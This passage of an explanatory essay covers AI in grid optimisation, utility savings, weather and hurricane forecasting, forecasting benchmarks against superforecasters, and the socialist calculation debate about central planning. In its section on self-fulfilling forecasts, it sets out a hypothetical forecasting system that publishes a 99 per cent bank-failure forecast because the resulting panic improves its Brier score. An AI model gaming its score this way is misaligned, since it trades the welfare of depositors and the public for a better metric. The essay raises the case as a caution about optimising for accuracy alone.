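where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, X measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles, which describe how far each voltage has got in its cycle. Doubling the difference in angle doesn't quite double the flow. Changing the voltage at one place alters the flow on every line that meets there.

AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest plan for running a grid that keeps every voltage within a narrow band, every line and power station within its limits, and the flows in balance at every junction. Two plans may both meet these requirements while a plan halfway between them breaks a limit. A program that improves its plan step by step can therefore end up with one that is cheaper than all similar plans but more expensive than the best. Operators often use a simplified version that treats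 voltage magnitudes as fixed and flows as proportional to differences in voltage angle, because linear programming can solve it quickly.

A neural network trained on many solved cases can produce a plan almost at once, but the plan may be impossible to carry out. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve such a network, which then found plans that met all the constraints in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. This reduces the need for slow corrections afterwards.

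A feasible plan can still be expensive, and Google DeepMind reports neither a cost saving nor use on a working grid. The 14 per cent was the network's own earlier result, so the rise does not show that it beats conventional software. Conventional software would also still have to handle the remaining cases. Other learned models have had trouble with both cost and feasibility. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026), a network's plan for a test grid with 2,312 junctions cost about 2.4 per cent more than the conventional program's. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a network whose plans came within 1 per cent of the reference cost but often broke the constraints, mostly because the power going into a junction did not exactly equal the power coming out.

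In 2012, staff at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) roughly estimated that the United States would save $6–19 billion a year if better dispatch software cut the cost of generating electricity by 5 per cent. The range depends on whether a megawatt-hour costs $30 or $100 to generate. The 5 per cent was an assumption, so the estimate mainly shows how much money is at stake. FERC still regards the software as worth improving. Its *Technical Conference* (2023) covered it over three days, beginning with methods for estimating the risk of shortages and line failures in bad weather.

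### Savings at American utilities

Power companies have begun to publish their own figures. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports NextEra Energy's claim that an AI tool had saved its customers more than $20 million by early September. The tool helps decide which power stations to run and when to shut them for maintenance. It also coordinates fuel, reserves and energy storage, according to *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (Smith, 2026), a post by a manager at Google, whose technology NextEra used to build the tool. NextEra's Florida utility serves about 12 million people (NextEra Energy, 2025). If the whole saving went to them, each would have gained less than $2 on average.

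Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, hopes to save money through better weather forecasts. When it underestimates demand, it has to buy power at short notice, often at a high price. Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (2026) quotes the utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, as saying that an error of one degree can change demand by about 100 megawatts and cost up to $100,000 an hour. That works out at $1,000 a megawatt-hour, twenty times the price of the expensive station in the example above. Smith puts the utility's target at up to $3 million a year, or about thirty of those hours. Unlike NextEra's figure, this is an expected saving.

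AI may also shorten the wait to join the grid. Before a new solar farm or data centre can connect, engineers must calculate whether it would overload any lines, often for many combinations of weather, demand and equipment failure. A fast approximate model could pick out the cases that need a careful calculation. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, and the utility Duke Energy have successfully used AI to streamline parts of this process. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

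### Lines, power stations and explanations

With a faster study, a solar farm's developer can learn sooner that the line is full, but someone must still build a bigger line. Santee Cooper serves 2 million people and plans to spend $10 billion on expanding its grid, according to Google Cloud's (2026) announcement of the partnership. The $3 million a year that the utility hopes to save on emergency power is 0.03 per cent of that sum. It also expects AI to cut the time needed to work out a financial scenario by up to 75 per cent. If this led to a better choice of what to build, the gain could be much larger than the saving on emergency power, though the utility would still have to build. *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project* (Howland, 2026) reported in June 2026 that state regulators had approved a new gas-fired power station for Santee Cooper and its partner,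 and had rejected the Sierra Club's request for a limit on its cost.

Utilities also have to explain their decisions to regulators, and to investigators after a blackout. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This has held back wider use. Wilson told reporters that accountability and risk management at Santee Cooper would stay with people. That is a reasonable precaution, but it creates extra work, as Google found when its operators had to carry out every cooling recommendation by hand.

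AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule suggests a way around this trade-off. AI found the rule, people read it before using it, and ordinary software now applies it, so an investigator could work out why a job went to a particular machine. A rule this short may not be able to run a power grid, where a good decision depends on thousands of measurements at once.

### When savings lead to more use

Efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people may use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to use more coal.

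Suppose a data centre needs 30 per cent less electricity for each task. If its customers then order 20 per cent more tasks, total use is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of what it was, so the saving is 16 per cent instead of 30 per cent. If orders rise by more than 43 per cent, the data centre uses more electricity than before.

Better control of cooling alone probably increases demand for computing only modestly. A controller that saves 3 per cent of a site's electricity makes computing only slightly cheaper, because machines account for much of the cost. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of a task, the task becomes 0.6 per cent cheaper. Even if customers then ordered 1.2 per cent more tasks, the site would use about 1.8 per cent less electricity.

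Better scheduling, by contrast, directly provides extra computing capacity. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system of that name, describes the benefit as more tasks completed on the same machines. As long as Google has more work than its computers can handle, nearly all the recovered capacity will go to new tasks, and very little will go to reducing its electricity bill. Those tasks are presumably useful to somebody, but a company can waste less without leaving more electricity for others.

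Evans and Gao wrote in 2016 that Google got about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier. Had the amount of computing stayed the same, Google's energy use would have dropped by about 70 per cent, but its electricity use kept growing. Only part of that growth was rebound, because people would have watched more videos and stored more photographs even without such a large gain in efficiency.

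Some of the companies that use AI to run grids better are also adding to electricity demand. NextEra and Google are developing several data-centre campuses of about a gigawatt each, according to TechRepublic's *Google and NextEra to Launch AI-Powered Grid by 2026* (2025). If cooling used a tenth of the electricity on a one-gigawatt campus and a controller cut cooling's share by 30 per cent, the campus would still need 970 megawatts.

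## Weather forecasts and the value of foresight

Santee Cooper, a South Carolina electric utility, hopes better weather forecasts will help it avoid buying emergency power. The same forecasts can help a farmer decide when to sow and a mayor decide whether to evacuate a town. Forecasts are a public good, so governments have mostly paid for them. AI already predicts the paths of hurricanes better than earlier methods did. How much people gain from better predictions depends on what they can do with the warning.

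### Simulating the weather and learning it

A conventional weather model is a physical simulation. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from the measured state of the air, and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until the forecast reaches next week, which takes a supercomputer. The model has to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud.

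A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather, and it doesn't solve these equations. In training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. A program compares the prediction with the historical record and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To make a forecast, the network starts from today's weather and predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its training data included nearly 20 terabytes of global weather records and the histories of almost 5,000 tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes.

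Forecasting a hurricane used to require two kinds of simulation. Air currents thousands of kilometres across steer the storm, so global models with large grid boxes predicted its path best. Its strength depends on processes close to its core, so predicting it required a local model with small boxes. WeatherNext predicts both using data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres. Specialists had thought that predicting strength required a much finer grid, and nobody fully understands why WeatherNext works so well.

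The learned model also takes less than a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can run it many times with small variations and see how often each outcome occurs. Google DeepMind produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance would be missing from a set of 50 about 60 per cent of the time, but almost never from a set of 1,000.

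AI weather models still depend on the older science. Physics-based models provided the baseline on which the AI models were trained, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Every forecast also needs fresh measurements from satellites, aircraft and weather stations, most of which taxpayers fund.

### The record on hurricanes

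*Nature* published the WeatherNext results in August 2026. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates the improvement with about a decade of progress at the earlier pace. A port that needs three days to move its ships can now decide using a forecast as accurate as the one it used to get only two days before a storm.

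In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA tested the same type of model on storms from 2025. For 90 per cent of the storms, it gave better probabilities for the storm's location than the leading European physical model. It still had weaknesses in predicting strength and in how widely its scenarios spread. If the scenarios are too similar, even a thousand of them will understate the chance of a surprise.

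Specialists at the National Hurricane Center make its official forecasts by studying many models, including Google DeepMind's, and then using their judgment. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The two were about level in predicting strength, and an aid that blends several models and corrects their usual errors did better than both. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

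Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from the Pacific, which had a record number of hurricanes. The Atlantic had one, Isaias, compared with seven in an average season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Isaias came in October, after the period that Lowry covers. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first had the storm heading for south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

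Not every learned model is this good. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has one that predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but predicted their strength so poorly that, Lowry notes, the historical average would have been better. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models tend to underestimate how strong storms will become. In tests on storms from 2025, the paper's correction cut the European model's error on strength to a third of what it had been.

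A smaller average error doesn't always make a forecast more useful. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had the lowest error of any forecast, but its predicted path jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Franklin says the official forecast settled on the right path sooner. Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness, because a county can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation on the same day. The AI model is superhuman at minimising the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, but forecasters have other aims too.

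### What a warning is worth

Meteorologists estimate the value of a forecast with the cost-loss model. Suppose a damaging storm hits a coastal warehouse in 20 per cent of years. The owner can protect the stock for $10,000. If a storm hits unprotected stock, the loss is $100,000.

| What the owner does | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Never protects the stock | 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000 |
| Protects it every year | $10,000 |
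| Protects it only in storm years, with perfect foresight | 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 |

Without a forecast, the owner does best by protecting the stock every year. Perfect foresight saves $8,000 a year compared with that, so this is the most any forecast can be worth to this owner.

Real forecasts miss some storms and give some false alarms. If a forecast predicts 90 per cent of storms and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years, following it costs an average of $1,800 a year for protection in storm years, $2,000 for missed storms and $800 for false alarms. The total is $4,600, so the forecast saves the owner $5,400 a year compared with always protecting the stock. If it predicts only 60 per cent of storms, the total rises to $10,000, the same as always protecting the stock, so the forecast is worth nothing to the owner even though it is far more accurate than guessing.

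The weaker forecast would help a neighbour whose protection costs $30,000. Without it, the neighbour does best by never protecting and loses $20,000 a year on average. Following the forecast cuts the average yearly cost to $14,000, a saving of $6,000.

Probabilities are more useful than a plain yes or no because each user can apply a different threshold. Protection is worth buying when the chance of a storm is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. That ratio is 10 per cent for the first owner and 30 per cent for the neighbour. If the storm hits the warehouses in 150 of 1,000 scenarios, and the model's probabilities are reliable, the chance is 15 per cent, so the first owner should act and the neighbour should not. A single predicted path passing 80 kilometres away would have given neither owner a reason to act.

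### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

The start of the monsoon is the most important date of the year for many Indian farmers. Seed sown too early can die in a dry spell, and a farmer who expects a short season may prefer to plant a different crop or less land. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts drew on Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with learned parts, and on the European Centre's learned model. The monsoon came early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, which the forecasts had predicted. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their plans, for example by sowing at a different time.

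Such surveys can't establish how much the messages helped, because nobody knows what the same farmers would have done without them. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) had already run a randomised trial in the state of Telangana, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*. It used an earlier statistical forecast of the monsoon's arrival, not one of the new AI models. The researchers divided 250 villages into three groups. One got the forecast more than a month ahead, another got insurance against a late monsoon, and the third got neither.

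Farmers who had counted on earlier rain got bad news from the forecast, so they planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who got good news spent more, and farmers also changed which crops they grew. The insured farmers invested more but didn't change crops, since insurance gave them no information about the coming season. Farmers with bad news harvested less, but they ended up with more savings after debts than similar farmers without a forecast, and some earned more from other businesses. The gain therefore came partly from not farming land that was likely to yield poorly, which a study of harvests alone would have counted as a loss.

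These farmers could act on the forecast because they had not yet planted. A forecast that arrives after a farmer has borrowed money for seed is worth much less, and so is a hurricane warning to someone with no car and no shelter nearby. In the cost-loss model, even perfect foresight saves nothing for someone who can't afford or reach protection. A government may get more benefit from a good forecast by paying for buses and shelters or by offering credit before the planting season.

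Even with better models, chaos limits how far ahead a particular day's weather can be predicted. Most meteorologists put that limit at about two weeks. Monsoon forecasts can extend further because they predict when the rainy season will start, which depends partly on ocean temperatures that change slowly. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, affects weather around the world. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026 months in advance, but it could not have predicted that early which day in October a hurricane would reach Destin.

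### Elections, interest rates and wars

Many large decisions depend on what people will do, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. The usual human standard for such forecasts is superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares AI systems with them on events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Epoch AI explains that the systems therefore can't have learned the answers in training. Some of the questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and conflicts, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

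ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Giving 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led by 0.017, about a year's progress for AI. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the market questions.

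Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone, though they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026.

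A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the latest round. A team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the team of the top ten.

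Some AI systems may forecast well partly because they can use prices set by people betting on prediction markets. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each market question, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 ForecastBench entries and found none that demonstrably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters came close but didn't demonstrably beat it either. An AI system that matches experts by starting from the market price is useful where a market exists, but it would need other evidence to predict whether a company's supplier will fail.

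In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that chance and missing information limit such forecasts more than the weaknesses of human minds do. The results so far are consistent with this but don't confirm it. AI systems went from clearly worse than professionals to about equal in roughly a year, and improving systems would have reached that level whether or not they could go much beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case if AI is still level with the best human teams after several more generations of models. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but in *Tetlock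 Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that he now thinks they are close.

AI forecasts would be valuable even if they were only as accurate as those of professionals, because they are cheap. The warehouse owner would not hire ten professionals to estimate the chance of a strike at the port if the answer could save at most a few thousand dollars. An AI system could estimate that chance and update the estimate every morning.

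### When people react to the forecast

A hurricane doesn't change course because somebody has predicted its path. People do react to forecasts about people, and this can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a disease has an 80 per cent chance of spreading through a city if nobody publishes a warning, and every ten points of published probability make people careful enough to lower the true chance by six points. If q is the published probability, the true one is

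0.8 − 0.6q

If a forecaster publishes 80 per cent, the true chance falls to 32 per cent. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, because publishing it makes the true chance 50 per cent as well. To find that figure, the forecaster must know how people will respond as well as how the disease spreads, and people may respond differently once they have learned how much to trust the forecaster.

When a forecast can change the outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate. A bank's customers might ignore any published chance of collapse below 20 per cent but rush to withdraw their money at anything higher. If the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing when they stay calm and a 99 per cent chance when they panic, "5 per cent" and "99 per cent" are both correct forecasts, and the forecaster's choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives.

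A system that aims only at a good Brier score would choose the forecast that causes the panic. If it publishes 5 per cent, its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. If it publishes 99 per cent, its expected score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Lower scores are better, and this one is lower because the collapse is nearly certain. This is a minor problem for ForecastBench as long as few people act on the answers. If governments and banks came to rely on such systems, it would no longer be safe to optimise them for accuracy alone.

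## Planning a whole economy: the calculation debate and AI

A cooling controller or a grid dispatcher manages one system with a known objective. Some socialists in the early twentieth century wanted to run a whole economy this way, with one authority deciding what every mine, factory and railway should produce. Hsieh and Klenow's estimates for Indian manufacturing suggest that putting workers and machines where they are most useful could bring large gains. But economists have argued for a century about whether any planner could work out where that is, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. AI has revived the debate because some of the old objections concern how much information one decision-maker can collect and process.

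### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered a state that owns all the factories, mines and machines. Its citizens could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have prices. But nobody would buy or sell machines or iron, so those would have no prices. Mises thought such a state could not tell whether a new railway was worth building. The railway would make transport cheaper but would use up iron, coal, machines and labour, and there is no way to subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. A market economy can compare them because they all have prices in money.

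Counting everything in hours of labour doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one product needs two units of a raw material and eight hours of further work, while another needs one unit and nine hours. If each unit of the material takes an hour to produce, both products count as ten hours of labour, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Mises conceded that a state could manage without prices if nothing ever changed, because it could keep doing what the earlier market economy had done.

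The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 with a scheme in which the government owns the major industries and a central board sets their prices, as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains. Managers of state firms use the cheapest method available and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises prices for goods in short supply and lowers them for goods in surplus.

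Suppose that at a price of p, factories order 200 − p tonnes of steel and mills produce p tonnes, so the two amounts match at a price of 100. If the board starts at 60, factories order 140 tonnes and mills produce 60, a shortage of 80. If the board then raises the price each month by a quarter of the shortage, the price goes to 80, then 90, then 95, and gets ever closer to 100, even though the board knows neither formula. If it instead raises the price by the whole shortage, the price goes to 140 and there is a surplus of 80. Cutting the price by that surplus returns it to 60, and the cycle repeats for ever. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed the process would settle down.

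In an essay written almost thirty years after his first proposal, he argued that computers had made the trial and error unnecessary, because a planner could enter the supply and demand equations and get all the prices in less than a second. He regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, but acknowledged that it could still handle some economic processes that were too complex for any computer.

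Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already argued that the main difficulty was that nobody has all the facts that go into the equations, not that the equations are hard to solve. Each person knows only a few of the facts, and what different people know often conflicts. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge that a certain ship has room tomorrow loses its value once the ship sails. It never gets into official statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge have to be left to the "man on the spot".

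That person also needs to know what is going on elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices supply most of that information. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to something else, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek thought they would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, even if they did not adjust perfectly.

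### Linear programming and shadow prices

In 1937 engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust brought a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad. According to Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, they had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood, and each machine worked faster on some kinds than on others. They wanted to peel as much wood as possible while keeping the five kinds in fixed proportions. Two years later, Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* extended his solution to farmland, building materials and freight. The method, now called linear programming, finds the largest possible value of a weighted sum when the limits are also weighted sums.

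Suppose a factory makes x pumps and y boilers. A pump is worth 3 points and needs 2 tonnes of steel and 1 hour of labour. A boiler is worth 2 points and needs 1 tonne and 1 hour. The factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 hours of labour, so the problem is to maximise

3x + 2y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80, with neither x nor y below zero.

| Plan | Steel used | Labour used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
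| 50 pumps, no boilers | 100 tonnes | 50 hours | 150 |
| No pumps, 80 boilers | 80 tonnes | 80 hours | 160 |
| 20 pumps, 60 boilers | 100 tonnes | 80 hours | 180 |

No plan can have a value above 180. The value, 3x + 2y, equals the steel used (2x + y), which cannot exceed 100, plus the labour used (x + y), which cannot exceed 80.

With one more tonne of steel, the best plan would be 21 pumps and 59 boilers, worth 181. With one more hour of labour instead, it would be 19 pumps and 62 boilers, also worth 181. Either one adds 1 to the plan's value, so steel and labour each have a shadow price of 1, just as an extra megawatt of line capacity was worth $30 an hour to the town with two power stations. Suppose an engineer proposes a new valve that takes 1 tonne of steel and 3 hours of labour. Those inputs are worth 4 points, so if the valve is worth less than that, the engineer can tell that the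 factory shouldn't make it without looking at the rest of the plan.

Shadow prices answer part of Mises's objection. They give steel and labour a common unit even though nobody has traded either, and a state that had them for iron, coal and machines could compare a railway's costs with its savings. But they depend on the values of the final goods, here 3 and 2, which have to come from consumers or the planner. Managers also can't use them alone to decide how much to make. At these prices the inputs for a pump cost exactly 3 and those for a boiler exactly 2, so every mix of the two breaks even, and the planner has to send managers quantities as well.

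They do little to answer Hayek's objection. Hayek wrote that even a single mind with all the facts would need a number of this kind for each scarce resource. But he denied that any mind could have all the facts, and the pump example assumes that the planner has them. If 10 of the 100 tonnes have rusted and only a storekeeper knows, nobody can carry out the plan for 20 pumps and 60 boilers. The best plan is now 10 pumps and 70 boilers, but a computer won't find it until somebody reports the rust.

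### Planning in the Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet government made little use of this work for decades. Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan, the state planning agency, to suggest reforming the prices it used, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. Even in the 1970s, Gardner reports, planners used linear programming mostly for transport and similar problems. The Soviet record is therefore mainly evidence about planning by command, and weaker evidence of what optimisation could have achieved.

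In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) credited Soviet planning with industrialising the country, supplying it in the Second World War and rebuilding it afterwards. In each case the government had a few urgent goals and could direct steel and labour towards them. He also acknowledged problems with his own methods. Much of the data had large errors, or did not exist because nobody had needed it before. His models described factories better than they described what consumers wanted. The state judged managers by official prices, so a manager who followed the models' shadow prices could look like a failure.

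Gardner retells a story about a Leningrad railway carriage factory that halved its scrap by using Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal. Steelworks in the region had been counting on that scrap, and the Communist Party summoned Kantorovich to answer a charge of sabotage. In a market, the price of scrap would have risen and the steelworks would have looked for other supplies. The plan had no such adjustment, so the steelworks ran short when the factory reduced its waste.

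Consumers fared worst under Soviet planning. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. He adds that the state set firms' planned profits as a percentage of their costs, so a firm could raise its profit by spending more. Maltsev was hardly neutral, since he belonged to an institute named after Mises, but he took the figure for missing goods from official Soviet statistics.

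Chile tried something more modest, Project Cybersyn, under President Salvador Allende in the early 1970s. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as a feedback system. Factories sent in frequent reports, statistical software picked out unusual figures, and people decided how to respond, passing only some problems up to a higher level. The system could draw attention to a factory running short of materials, but it wasn't designed to calculate the best plan for the country and couldn't have done so. A military coup ended Allende's government in 1973, so nobody knows how Cybersyn would have performed if it had run for longer.

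### A model of central and local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether Hayek's argument would still hold if AI could do all the mental work that people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of its two cafés. The three first decide who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they share the proceeds.

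How hard people work depends on how much of the result they will keep, which depends on what they could do without the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds among headquarters and two managers by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can't work with each other without headquarters. In a third of the orders, a given manager joins last and completes the team. In a sixth, the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining half, the manager joins before headquarters does.

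Let v be the value of a little extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and one café. Two numbers describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination gain. The same effort is worth λv when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α (alpha) is the manager's independence. The effort is worth αv to a manager who owns the café and runs it alone.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward for the extra effort includes λv/6. If the managers own them, it includes v/6 + αv/2. The rest of the reward is the same in both cases, so central ownership gives the manager a stronger reason to work when

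λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger reason to put in effort when it owns the cafés. If coordination raises the value of effort enough, the managers also work harder under central ownership, and the business produces more. The gain needed depends on α, the share of the value a manager could get alone. It must be more than 60 per cent when α is 0.2, and more than 150 per cent when α is 0.5. Central ownership may still be better with a smaller gain, because headquarters' own effort may matter more than the managers'.

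All this assumes that headquarters can use the cafés without the managers. Suppose instead that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the customers, and that the manager can't pass this knowledge on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call such knowledge inalienable. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager turns up, the other café stands idle and there is nothing to coordinate. Owning the cafés therefore doesn't make headquarters work harder, while the managers work less hard because they can no longer run a café alone. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion derived from incentives.

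AI can change the result by making knowledge transferable, so that headquarters can own it. Much of what a manager knows is tacit, but a program can recover some of it from records of past choices, as Amazon does with delivery routes. Walmart can find in its sales records which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper may remember. Once the knowledge is transferable, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

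AI also lets headquarters handle more information. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can coordinate only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must be above 6 if headquarters can track only 20 cafés, but above 1.2 if it can track all of them.

### Evidence from cookie shops and supermarkets

Companies were centralising decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that the four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose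 from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. They cite evidence that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

These trends fit the model, but they could have other causes, such as cheaper transport or lax competition law. They are also weak evidence about a planned economy. Walmart plans what it stocks, but it buys from suppliers at prices it did not set alone, and it can see what its competitors charge. A planner for the whole economy would have neither set of prices to guide it. Mises made this point about state firms, arguing that a state railway could keep sensible accounts as long as a market around it supplied the prices.

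### When local decisions keep their advantage

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI may instead transfer knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, the local routines are already written down in a manual, and headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave café owners that knowledge, they might not need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. He also notes that online platforms such as Shopify already handle payments and logistics for small sellers, who still make their own business decisions.

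Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but think headquarters will still have the advantage where the gains from coordination are large. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of λ, which neither side has measured. The outcome also depends on who gets the best AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread as quickly as the internet did, unless a few developers restrict it. He also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. By the same reasoning, he says, AI that empowers individuals could just as well lead to an age of small entrepreneurs.

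Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions under which local decisions would stay better:

- A person on the spot notices something that no sensor records, such as a customer's hesitation.
- The case is too rare for a system to have learned from similar ones.
- A message to the centre takes too long. A rover on Mars has to avoid a rock by itself, and trading programs sit next to the stock exchange to save fractions of a second.
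- The law or public opinion requires a human decision, as with a judge's sentence.

The delays would remain even if AI made every decision, but a machine would then make the local decisions too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect all of these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They acknowledge that local control may work better in turbulent periods, which could include the transition to such an economy.

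### A simulated contest between plan and market

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero published an analysis of a computer simulation that compares a planner with a market. Each simulated economy has 150 industries, and a separate program scores the outcome on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. Averaged over ten economies, the planner's loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. A version of the market with smoother prices and more protection against shortages scored 0.27. The planner also did better in five further economies and under every set of weights for the eleven losses. A search for conditions in which the improved market would do better than the planner found none.

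The planner uses a method called input–output analysis. Making steel takes coal and machinery, and making those takes steel. If A lists how much of each good goes into a unit of every other and d lists what final users want, total output x has to satisfy

x = Ax + d

For instance, if making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, the economy has to make 125 tonnes to deliver 100. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, solves the equation, and prioritises essential goods.

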